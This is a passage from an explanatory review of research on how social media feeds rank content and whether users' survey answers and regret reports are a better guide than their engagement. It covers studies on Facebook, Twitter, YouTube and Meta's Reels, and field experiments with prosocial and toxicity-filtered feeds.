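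Facebook's feed was therefore between what people said and what they did, slightly closer to what they said. This fits a system that learns from behaviour but also uses other information.

Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends. They think this is because people take more care over adding a friend than over reacting to a post, and users in a separate survey did report deliberating more. The comparison with posts is imperfect, though, because the researchers asked how familiar each suggested friend was rather than whether the user wanted to add them.

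### Why asking people has opposite effects

Ranking Facebook posts by users' ratings would have shown people fewer posts from their own racial group, but ranking tweets by users' answers gave people a more one-sided view of politics. Milli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two studies defined a person's group differently and because people feel differently about racial and political groups.

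Facebook users rated posts by people of other races about as highly as posts by people of their own race, but their behaviour favoured their own race. Ranking by ratings would therefore reduce that bias. On Twitter, users said they preferred tweets from their own political side. Their behaviour may have brought them more tweets from the other side, particularly if they stopped to argue, and ranking by their stated preferences would remove those tweets. Milli and colleagues conclude that political loyalty is partly a quick reaction but may also reflect what people want after thinking about it.

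People may also be more honest about politics than about race. It is socially acceptable to say you don't want to read tweets by the other party, but few people would want to be seen giving lower ratings to friends of another race. Agan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by not telling participants what the study was about. When they asked 50 of them to guess, none mentioned race. Participants therefore probably didn't deliberately hide a bias, though people can avoid looking prejudiced even when they don't suspect they are being tested for it.

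The platforms also differed. Many of the Facebook posts came from friends, while 43% of the tweets in Twitter's algorithmic feed came from accounts the participant didn't follow. A friend's holiday photographs give people less to argue about than a stranger's opinion on immigration. Whether a survey-based feed would be more or less varied probably depends on the subject and on who is posting.

### The size of the gap, and what snapshots miss

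In the Twitter audit, participants wanted 65 of every 100 tweets that the engagement-ranking algorithm chose, were indifferent to 22 and didn't want 13. Even a perfect survey-based system could have improved on only the remaining 35. The gap was wider for politics, where more than one tweet in five was unwanted, but about 30% of feeds contained no political tweets. People who use the site for other topics, such as basketball, may have little to gain from a redesign.

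The political gap may also be smaller for typical users than for the people in this study. Democrats made up 56% of participants, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. If the algorithm suits Democrats less well than Republicans, as Epstein and colleagues found on X, a sample with more Republicans might have objected to fewer political tweets.

Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one can understate the algorithm's effect, because the algorithm also influences whom people follow. People may also have learned to write angrier tweets because angry tweets spread. Milli and colleagues point out that both feeds would then contain the angrier tweets, so comparing the two would miss that part of the effect.

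All three groups recorded what the platforms were already showing and did not change people's everyday feeds, so they can't tell us whether users would have stayed with a different feed or whether the people posting would have adapted to it. They also can't isolate the cause of the mismatch. A platform could test the explanation about replies, for example, by lowering the weight of replies for a random half of its users and checking whether those users' feeds moved closer to their values.

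All three studies also take people's answers as the standard and count any difference from them as the algorithm's error. Someone who reads every furious thread about an election may tell a researcher that they don't want such tweets. They may be tired of them, or they may be giving the answer that seems respectable. In the second case, the algorithm's ranking may reflect what they want better than their survey answer does.

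## Are survey answers and reports of regret a reliable guide?

When people read posts they say they don't want, one way to check whether they mean it is to ask if they regret reading them. Regret seems like good evidence because people who admit to it are criticising their own choices, but it can cover several different complaints. Someone may wish they hadn't watched a particular video, wish they had stopped after ten minutes instead of an hour, or wish they didn't reach for the app whenever they wait for a lift. A better ranking could keep that video out of their feed, but it would do less to shorten the session and probably nothing to change the habit of reaching for the app.

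### Regret about a video

The best-known collection of regrets about individual items is Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been campaigning since 2019 for YouTube to open up its recommendation system. Mozilla built a browser extension with a button for reporting regrettable videos, and 37,380 people installed it. Between July 2020 and May 2021 they sent 3,362 reports, 71% of them about videos that YouTube had recommended.

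The 71% figure means little, though it got most of the attention. The journalist Casey Newton pointed out, according to Tubefilter (2021), that recommendations account for most of the time people spend watching YouTube, so they should account for most of the regrets too. YouTube itself had said that 70% or more of watch time came from recommendations.

Mozilla's better evidence is that volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they had searched for, a rate about 45% higher. This comparison answers Newton's objection, but it doesn't show that the algorithm picked worse videos, because people who had joined a campaign about the algorithm may have been quicker to report videos it recommended than ones they had found themselves.

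Only 1,662 of the volunteers, or 4.4%, ever sent a report, and even among recommended videos they reported about one in 720. Removing every reported video would therefore barely change most people's feeds. People who have to press a button will mostly do so when something appals them, and Mozilla's examples fit that: a false story about ballot fraud, a sexual parody of *Toy Story*, and a conspiracy theory about children's blood. Many of these reports read more like "this shouldn't be on YouTube" than "I wish I had spent the time on something else".

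Still, the volunteers noticed things that a reviewer would have missed. Research assistants reviewed a third of the reports, and Mozilla estimates from their verdicts that only about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules or were unfit to recommend. If the other 88% were regrettable, only the viewers could explain why.

Mozilla's follow-up, *Does This Button Work?*, tested what happens when people tell YouTube that they don't want a video. Of 22,722 participants, 6,147 (27%) rejected at least one recommendation, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. The Independent's *YouTube's 'dislike' button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say* reports that "Don't recommend channel" was 43% effective at reducing unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history was 29% effective, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. Even a sincere complaint about a video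 may therefore do little to change what YouTube recommends.

Researchers can find milder regrets by asking about them directly. For *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, about what they call tolerance, such as carrying on with a video after realising that it isn't interesting. They described situations, such as watching a video at high speed, instead of asking people whether they "tolerated" things. Respondents often recognised the experience and associated it with wasted time and frustration, though a log of clicks would have recorded each of these videos as a success.

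Zou and colleagues then tested the idea on a video platform with millions of users. When they stopped treating signs of tolerance as signs of interest, the share of people who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. The survey had revealed a mistake in how the platform interpreted its data, and defenders of engagement ranking should welcome that kind of correction.

### Regret about the time

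A person can enjoy every video and still regret the session. In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), 21 people, mostly undergraduates, answered a short survey when they closed a social media app, rating 1,445 sessions over a week. They scored their regret from 1 to 7 and said whether they had spent less or more time than they intended.

Overshooting predicted regret much better than session length did, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.20 respectively. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the effect of length fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the effect of overshooting hardly changed, from 0.76 to 0.72. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which harm comes from the videos people watch after they wanted to stop. It also suggests that a daily time limit is a crude remedy, because it treats a planned hour and an unplanned one alike.

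But participants reported the intention and the regret together, after the session. Someone who feels bad about twenty minutes on Instagram may decide they had only meant to stay for five. Part of the 0.48 could therefore come from people reporting one feeling twice. Asking "how long do you want to stay?" when the app opens would avoid this.

Regret also depends on what else the person could have been doing. Participants regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. about 0.3 points more than daytime ones, after allowing for session length. Ahmed and colleagues expected the same of sessions that interrupted work, but their estimate was too uncertain to tell. A ranking model trained on reports of regret could therefore penalize content because of when people saw it.

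The time of day can affect how often people regret what they watch. Suppose they regret 20% of what they watch by day and 50% of what they watch after midnight, regardless of the content. If 80% of cookery viewing happens by day and 80% of music viewing happens after midnight, people will regret 26% of the cookery clips they watch and 44% of the music clips. A model trained on their answers will demote music, even though people regret both equally at any given hour. A platform can correct for the time of day, but not for circumstances it can't observe, such as a viewer having an exam the next day.

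Better ranking might worsen people's regret about staying too long, because they may find a more enjoyable feed harder to leave. Natural stopping points or reminders of how long they had meant to stay would help more.

### Regret about the habit

*Reflect, not Regret* (2021), by Hyunsung Cho and colleagues, looked inside the apps. For a week the researchers logged which features 29 Android users opened on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and KakaoTalk (a Korean messaging app), asked them about regret as they went along, and interviewed them afterwards. They found three patterns:

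- Feeds of followed accounts encouraged people to check out of habit, and soon ran out of anything rewarding.
- Recommendations placed next to a useful feature, such as Instagram's suggested posts beside its search box, drew people away from what they had come to do.
- Streams of very short recommended videos kept people watching "just a bit more".

The finding about followed accounts suggests that limiting a feed to friends would not necessarily prevent regret. A person could still check such a feed thirty times a day and regret it each time.

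Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, recorded more detail about fewer people. Their 17 participants let an app take a screenshot every five seconds during a sample of their phone use. When participants opened each app, they said why they were opening it. At 8 p.m. they reviewed the screenshots and rated how much they regretted each session. This design is stronger than asking about intentions afterwards, because participants stated their purpose before they knew how the session would turn out.

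Across 3,946 sessions, people most regretted those they had begun with "no specific goal", followed by those whose purpose was to browse social media. One participant said that going on Facebook as "a nice break" felt fine but going there to put off a task didn't, even though the posts could have been identical.

GPT-4o, which agreed with human coders 79% of the time, sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity. Participants most regretted looking at recommended posts and comments. They regretted looking at posts from accounts they followed somewhat less, and regretted messaging and searching least. Their regret about comments matters for ranking because a platform that weights replies heavily will favour posts with long comment threads. When participants opened one of these apps to communicate, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, though this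 raised their regret only slightly.

These results don't show that recommending a post makes people regret seeing it. People who open the feed without a purpose probably see more recommended posts, and they may regret the session because they had no purpose. To test whether recommendations cause regret, an experiment would have to change the feed without changing people's reasons for opening it.

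For habitual use, a pause before an app opens may work better than any change to its ranking. Ahmed and colleagues cite a field experiment with 280 people in which an app called One Sec made users wait briefly before opening certain apps and gave them the option not to continue. Participants opened those apps 57% less often over six weeks.

Participants in all these diary studies had agreed to have their phone use monitored, and most were interested in the subject or the payment, which was $200 in Guo and colleagues' study. Participants in that study could also delete any session they didn't want the researchers to see, which may have removed some of the sessions they regretted most.

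### Choices that cost something

Economists distrust reports of regret because people can express regret without acting on it. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people would act on it, in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They offered a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use of Facebook, Instagram and other apps. Nobody paid these people to use the limits, and anyone happy with their own use would have had no reason to set any. Yet over twelve weeks the group used the apps about 22 minutes a day less, a fall of 16%.

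Another group earned money for cutting down over three weeks. They kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the limits are hard to explain without self-control problems. Sugden had suggested estimating how many people feel they have a problem from how many use tools that restrain them, and when researchers put such a tool on people's phones, use fell substantially.

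The experiment supports what people say about time and habit. It provides very little evidence about what should be in the feed, since the limits applied to whole apps. A user who caps Instagram at half an hour might want the same kinds of posts, only fewer of them, or might have set no limit if the posts had been better.

Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists found a different problem with using behaviour as a guide to what people want in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked American college students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which suggests that the students valued both platforms. But the same users would on average have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, deactivate TikTok,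 and $10 for Instagram.

People who would prefer that nobody used the platform probably stay because being the only one to leave would be worse. If so, their daily visits show only that they don't want to be left out. A company can't detect this by measuring retention, no matter how long it waits.

Item-level surveys, like engagement data, can't detect a user's wish that a platform didn't exist. A student could truthfully rate every video five stars and still wish that TikTok would vanish from campus. Bursztyn and colleagues' result therefore shows a limit of both kinds of feed-level data, but it doesn't help a designer choose which posts to show. Researchers would have to ask about the platform as a whole to find such a preference, and acting on it would probably require a decision by a university or a government.

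### How an honest answer can mislead

The wording of a question affects the answer, as Facebook's choice of "good for the world" showed. Regret surveys have the same weakness. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, the correlation between regretting something and finding it meaningful was only −0.18. Someone can regret a meaningful conversation because it ran past midnight, or watch something pointless without regretting it. A feed that minimised regret would therefore differ a good deal from one that maximised meaning, even though both would be based on what users say.

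Guo and colleagues explain that psychologists distinguish regret about a bad outcome from regret about a bad decision, but deliberately let their participants use the word "regret" for either. They also cite a well-known finding that people regret what they did more in the short run, but what they failed to do more in the long run. A survey that appears right after a video can only pick up regrets about things done. Goodrow might well have pressed "no regrets" after each funny video and only years later regretted never having learned the language.

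A more mundane problem with rating scales is that people tend to give four or five stars to things they chose to watch, partly because they chose them and partly out of politeness. Suppose nine in ten viewers give each of two videos at least four stars, but one gets mostly fives and the other mostly fours. YouTube's "valued watchtime" counts time on four-star and five-star videos alike, so it would treat these two videos equally. Asking viewers which one they would rather have seen would distinguish the two.

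Some people also give consistently higher scores than others. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, about 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between participants. Comparing each answer with the same person's usual answer removes most of that problem, and the researchers did this when they trained a model to predict regret.

Memory seems to be less of a problem over short periods. Participants who answered within an hour reported about the same regret however long they had waited. Guo and colleagues preferred to ask in the evening because they thought people needed time to reflect. Neither study collected two answers about the same session, so we don't know how often people's answers change overnight.

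People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Anderson and Wood (2023) compared habitual and less habitual posters on Facebook and Instagram. The less habitual posters became more active after others had reacted to an earlier post, but reactions made no difference to the habitual posters, even though they said they cared about them. A platform that believed them would show them more likes and see no change. But a platform would also go wrong if it took their frequent posting as proof of how much they enjoyed it.

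### Curating a feed for somebody else

How much people distort their answers to look good is harder to measure, because they rarely admit it. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to avoid this bias in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* by having young Americans design a news feed for an imaginary person.

First, participants spent one minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts and were told to react instinctively. Then they saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. Limiting the coins is a sensible way to keep people from giving everything four stars, because each coin given to one post leaves fewer for the others. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from sources that the company NewsGuard rated as reliable, but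 they didn't engage more with such posts.

The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of post one coin or none. They interviewed only people with a gap, 20 in all, aged 19 to 24. Just 4 of the 38 eligible people had shown no gap, but the definition was broad. People had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so giving a post one coin didn't mean they wanted to see no more like it. The instructions also encouraged people to be quick in one task and thoughtful in the other, which would tend to produce a gap.

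In the interview, each participant chose one of three personas: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They described an ideal feed for that person, then ranked or discarded each of 15 posts, explaining their decisions aloud. Finally, they compared the result with the same posts sorted by the engagement each had originally received on Facebook.

The curated feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed left-leaning and right-leaning content about as much as the engagement feed did. Most participants preferred their own version, and one called the engagement feed a "war zone". Eleven of the 20 mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, while five mentioned entertainment.

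Four people produced something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they imagined they were a company that needed to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but picked attention-grabbing posts by mistake because they didn't know which sources were reliable. Their values were the same as everyone else's, so a survey about values would not have shown the difference.

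The persona probably made people more candid about some things, since nobody had to defend their own viewing. But it also changed the question, because what a person would choose for an 18-year-old stranger is closer to what they think a feed ought to contain than to what they would like to see after work. Kim and colleagues say they wanted judgements about what should guide a feed, and they acknowledge that the persona may have taken participants further from how they think about their own feeds.

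Participants still wanted to look good, since they were explaining their choices to a researcher on a recorded call, and choosing gossip for a stranger can be as embarrassing as admitting to wanting it oneself. The interview guide also called for discussing values "such as relevance, diversity, trustworthiness, educational value". All four were among the six values that participants named.

The political balance in Kim and colleagues' study calls for particular caution. Their participants chose a political mix of posts for somebody else, from a set that the researchers had deliberately balanced, whereas people judging tweets for their own feeds in Milli and colleagues' audit preferred those from their own side. Young adults may be more open-minded than the average Twitter user, or people may think balance is good for others. Having half the participants curate for themselves and half for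 a persona would help distinguish between these explanations.

The method is a fairly good way to find out what people think a public news feed should be like. It is less useful for finding out their private tastes, because it mostly replaces one flattering picture of those tastes with another.

### Answers that the feed has helped to write

Even a candid answer may reflect what the feed has shown someone as much as their own interests. Twins with the same interests might join a platform on the same day. One happens to click on a baking video and the other on a political one, and the platform shows each of them more of the same for a year. If each twin then says they want more of what they have been getting, a ranking based on their answers would preserve a difference that began with chance clicks.

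In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, gaining the algorithmic feed changed people's political views and whom they followed. If X had then surveyed them about the posts they wanted, its ranking would have influenced their answers. The effect over seven weeks was small, but most users have had the algorithm for years. Switching users to a neutral feed before surveying them wouldn't necessarily restore their earlier preferences, because the views and follows of people who lost the algorithm didn't shift back.

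Behaviour has the same defect, so this isn't a reason to prefer clicks. If anything, clicks have it worse, because people can only click on what the feed offers, whereas a survey can cover things the feed has never shown them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants recalled liking a single conspiracy theory post and getting a flood of similar ones. That person could still say the flood was unwelcome, which could not be learned from their earlier like.

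People also adapt their behaviour to the algorithm. Research that Zou and colleagues review finds that users form theories about how a feed works and like or hide posts to steer it, even when this doesn't match their interest in those posts. Such a like is closer to a request than to a revealed preference. People may also answer surveys strategically once they realise that their answers affect the ranking.

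### When to believe the answer

A survey answer deserves more weight than behaviour when the behaviour took almost no thought. If a video starts by itself and someone watches for eight seconds, then says they didn't want it, their answer is better evidence than the eight seconds. The same is true of a session that began without a purpose. The answer is even stronger evidence if the question was about something the person had just seen, if neither reply sounded more respectable than the other, and if they later did something inconvenient that was consistent with their answer, such as blocking a channel or setting a limit.

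Behaviour should count for more than a survey answer when the behaviour was deliberate and the question was vague. Someone who subscribes to a boxing channel, searches for old fights and sets aside Saturday evening to watch them has told the platform more than they did by ticking "documentaries" on a list of interests. General questions about what kind of news people want are especially weak evidence, because people can give an answer that makes them look good without giving anything up. Reports from volunteers can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is, and no weighting can make a few thousand campaigners representative of YouTube's audience.

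When what users say conflicts with what they engage with, and neither is obviously the better guide, the platform can ask a more precise question instead of choosing between them. A nurse who says at midnight that six celebrity videos weren't worth the time could mean that the videos were bad, that six was too many, or that opening the app was a mistake. A follow-up could ask whether the nurse would rather have watched something else or stopped sooner. If the answer is "stopped sooner", moving the celebrity videos down the feed won't help.

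## Do users end up better off, and what does it cost the platform?

A sincere answer to a well-worded question doesn't show that acting on it will help the user. The nurse may want fewer celebrity videos and be no happier without them. Testing this requires changing some people's feeds and comparing those people with others whose feeds stayed the same. Several experiments have done this, but only some ranked by what users said they wanted. The rest used goals that a company or researchers had chosen.

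### One article for the ideal self

The most direct test comes from Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, people rated on 100-point scales how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to, and said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to estimate both kinds of preference for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

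In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts, and each got a recommendation from the remaining ten articles. Each was randomly assigned to receive the article one model predicted they would actually most want to read, the article another model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or any of the ten. The key comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the models picked different articles. The model of actual preferences more often picked a story about a paternity scandal, while the model of ideal preferences more often picked tips on personal finance.

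Both kinds of tailored recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. Compared with each other, they had different strengths:

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it (seven-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
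| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |

(The last column follows from the published test statistics if the two groups were about the same size.)

People enjoyed the "ideal" article less but thought it did them more good. The benefits are small to moderate, and they are largest on the questions closest in meaning to "ideally". Someone who has just read an article about saving for retirement would find it hard to say that one about a paternity scandal would have left them better off. Nobody checked whether the readers later saved any money. The extra 35 cents a month was a hypothetical payment, and almost half of the people in a pilot study had said they would pay nothing.

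The first row shows how people chose between the recommended article and a random one from the ten. In the "ideal" group, 60% said they would rather read the random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, which makes the ratings easier to compare but is unlike a feed, where people benefit only from what they open. If people who decline an article get nothing, the "ideal" article has to be worth over 30% more to each reader than the tempting one for users as a whole to be better off with it (52/40 = 1.3). The benefits in the table were, however, similar for people who had chosen the article and people who hadn't.

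The participants in the training study decided for themselves what "ideal" meant, since the researchers left the word undefined and never labelled an article as good for anyone. But the researchers chose the ten articles, and they picked ones for which people's actual and ideal ratings differed. When they simulated the recommendations on the training data, the ideal-preference model's article scored 14.8 points higher on ideal preference than the actual-preference model's article, and only 4.4 points lower on actual preference. An ordinary feed may not offer such a favourable trade-off. The two models would also have recommended the same article to about half of the people in the training study, so the benefits would be roughly half as large when averaged over everyone.

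Khambatta and colleagues hope that algorithms can learn each person's ideals, so that no designer has to decide what is best for everybody. Their data offers only modest support for this. The articles the model picked for each person's ideals scored 68.3 out of 100 on average, but giving everyone the single most "ideal" article would have scored 65.1. Personalisation helped twice as much with actual preferences. Perhaps people's ideals about reading really are alike, or perhaps they share an idea of which articles it is respectable to want.

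The experiment also recommended only one article to each person, so it can't show whether people would keep coming back. A reader might be glad of one piece about pensions but tired of the subject by the fifth. Participants said they were slightly more likely to use the service again, but they were predicting their own behaviour a few minutes after reading.

### What platforms found in longer tests

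Platforms can test ranking changes on real feeds for months. The best-documented test of effects on well-being was of Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". According to Cunningham and colleagues, the switch raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% compared with a holdout group. If that is a relative increase, a starting share of 30% would have risen to 30.15%. Changes in users' answers about whether the feed was relevant, or showed people who were important to them, were barely significant or not significant.

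Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about their general well-being and found no difference between those with the new ranking and a group held back from it for six months. With so many people, and groups of similar size, the survey would probably have detected an effect as small as 0.02 SD. The new ranking therefore did very little for the average user's well-being. But Facebook had only replaced one set of engagement weights with another, so we can't infer from this result what a feed ranked by survey answers would do.

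Facebook's 15-day test of "worth your time" ranking comes closer to showing whether users end up better off, but the 12% fall in views of misinformation measures what people saw, not how they felt. Exposure is much easier to change than satisfaction. If a platform ranks nudity lower, for example, fewer people will report seeing it. When Instagram hid like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being stayed the same.

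Whether a change appears to hurt the business can also depend on how long the company tests it. When Facebook penalised clickbait and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, people who got the change used the platform less at first than people who didn't, but later used it more. A test of a few weeks would have made both policies look bad for business.

Both companies used quality scores, so these tests only suggest that use could fall at first and then recover under a survey-based ranking. Facebook dropped the stronger version of its "bad for the world" model after early tests, so it is unclear whether visits would have recovered or kept falling.

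Positive results from companies also call for caution because companies tend to publish results about systems they have decided to keep, and they rarely keep a system that drives users away. Their papers therefore probably understate the conflict between serving users and keeping them. One such positive result is Meta's survey model for Reels, which raised both survey ratings and engagement. The less flattering "bad for the world" results reached the public through a newspaper.

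### A survey chosen because it predicts return

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. Meta has since published some. To find a question that would predict whether people come back, Bakhshi and colleagues asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They call the answer "Retentive Relevance". Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and asked separate samples whether a video had been worth their time or matched their interests.

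They then tried to predict which users would return to watch videos the next day. A model given a month of each user's history, but no survey answers, was right 78% of the time. Adding users' answers about how likely they were to return raised this to 83%. Among users with little history, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%, and a "very likely" answer was a stronger sign that they would return than a like, comment or share. Adding the "worth your time" answers didn't improve the predictions.

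In a 14-day live test, Meta used predicted answers to this question to raise or lower videos in the ranking. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of ±0.026 percentage points. At that rate, someone who opens the app ten times a day would make about one extra visit a year. This is negligible for the user, but a platform with a billion such users would gain three million visits a day. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and presses of "not interested" by 2.6%.

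The forecast improved much more than the feed did, possibly because people's answers partly reflect how they feel about the app rather than the post. People who are fond of an app may say they will be back whichever video they have just seen. Their answers help predict who will return, but a ranking system has to predict which of two videos would do more to bring the same person back. This would also explain why interest matching hardly improved the forecast, even though Meta reports that ranking by it improved retention on Reels.

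Choosing a question because it predicts return also changes what the survey measures. Suppose that a platform asks about two kinds of video and gets these answers:

| Share of viewers who agree | Bicycle repair guide | Celebrity divorce, part three of nine |
|---|---|---|
| "This was worth my time" | 85% | 45% |
| "I am likely to return for more like this" | 35% | 70% |

The figures are invented, but users could honestly give both sets of answers. People whose brakes now work have no reason to come back for another guide, while people left on a cliffhanger have a reason to return. If the company tries both questions and keeps the one that better predicts whether users return, it will choose the second question and show more of the divorce story.

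When users answer "Are you likely to come back?", they predict their own behaviour, which may be behaviour they regret. The nurse might truthfully answer "very likely" at midnight while wishing it weren't so. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users would give the same answer for a feed that benefits them greatly and one that barely does. Ranking by this question therefore has an aim similar to that of the engagement ranking it is supposed to correct, even though it uses a survey.

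Users' average answers about returning and about time well spent had a correlation of 0.63 within similar types of content, and the correlation was higher for practical subjects such as learning and DIY. The fall in complaints also suggests that the new ranking removed some videos that people disliked. So the question about returning probably does capture some of what users value. But a company that chooses between questions by their effect on retention will discard the part of users' interests that doesn't bring them back, which is the part the survey was meant to capture.

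Bakhshi and colleagues presented the measure in an earlier version of the paper as a remedy for signals that fail to capture long-term satisfaction. The version published in 2026 is more careful. Its title still includes "Long-Term User Value", but it describes the results as evidence about whether users return over a short period and says they "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects".

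### Feeds built for a public purpose

Other experiments have changed feeds towards goals that users didn't choose. The largest is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, who wanted to reduce hostility between supporters of the two main American parties. A browser extension altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five new ones, three of which had won a competition judged by academics:

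- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same but also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected to appeal to both average Democrats and average Republicans.
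- The last added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings.

Taken together, the new feeds reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as a benefit.

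Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their scores on an index of questions, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively, fell by 0.038 SD. The drop was largest for the feed with extra news (0.068 SD) and the one that challenged stereotypes (0.064 SD). General well-being, news knowledge and empathy for the other side didn't change significantly.

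The evidence that people's experience got worse is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. With ten independent tests, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for polarization even if there were no real effects. But two earlier field experiments found similar falls, of 2.1 points and about 1 point, which makes a fluke less likely.

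Nobody knows why the new feeds were less pleasant. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people, and that some feeds may have removed posts that users valued. The second explanation can't account for the feed with extra news, which removed nothing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team didn't first improve the feeds through user testing. A platform that asked people about the inserted posts and dropped the unpopular ones might keep much of the benefit while annoying users less.

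The new feeds had only a small effect on time spent, and not always a negative one. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, although the feed designed to appeal to both parties reduced time there. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't necessarily the best possible for either business or society. By comparison, time spent fell by a fifth when Facebook users got a mostly chronological feed. The changes here were probably smaller because the new feeds kept most of what the platforms' own systems had selected.

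A more peaceful electorate mainly benefits the public. If achieving it makes users' feeds slightly worse, a company can defend the decision as good for the public, but it can't say that it is giving users what they want. Some members of the team are now building tools that would let Bluesky users choose such feeds themselves. That would answer the objection, but the people who most need a calming political feed may not choose one.

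### When a cleaner feed made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding abuse was a riskier way to help users than adding news, even though it seems much safer. Three of the four researchers also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of human raters would call them toxic, roughly meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Toxic content made up 7.75% of what the comparison group saw and almost none of what the treated group saw.

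After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people whose feeds had been filtered. On the standard questionnaires, the difference was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and about 1 point out of 27 for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31% in the whole sample at the start.

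Disruption to the feed alone doesn't seem to explain why treated participants' symptoms got worse. Some people in the comparison group had a similar amount of content hidden at random, and their symptoms didn't. Treated participants were also no more likely than others to say their experience of social media had changed, so they probably weren't reacting to the idea of being censored.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier. A friend's angry post about the council is unpleasant, but it also shows that the friend is there and cares about something. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and symptoms worsened most among people whose feeds had many posts from friends and other ordinary users. The effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook, 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics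 more than friendships.

These results come from 664 people, fewer than half of those who enrolled. People dropped out at similar rates in all groups, which helps keep the comparison fair, but the small sample makes the estimate imprecise. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. The 12-point rise is also surprisingly large, because an average shift of 0.15 SD would move only about 5% of people past that threshold if symptoms followed a bell curve. The loneliness figure comes from an even smaller group, about 170 people surveyed before and after, and falls to 0.21 SD when the researchers include later answers from other participants.

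The filter relied on a classifier, and participants had never said which posts they wanted removed. A survey-based feed would have removed different ones. Most of the toxic political posts in people's feeds that clearly took a side favored the reader's own. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by users' answers kept attacks on the other party and removed attacks on the reader's own. If hostile posts from allies provide companionship, a feed based on users' answers would preserve more of it but do less to reduce political hostility.

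The trial is still a reason to be cautious about relying on item-level surveys, which ask people about individual posts. Someone might sincerely say they don't want a cousin's rants, then feel more alone when the rants disappear because they miss the cousin. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting warnings on toxic posts that readers can still open, letting people set their own thresholds, or filtering friends more lightly than public figures. Their experiment didn't test any of these.

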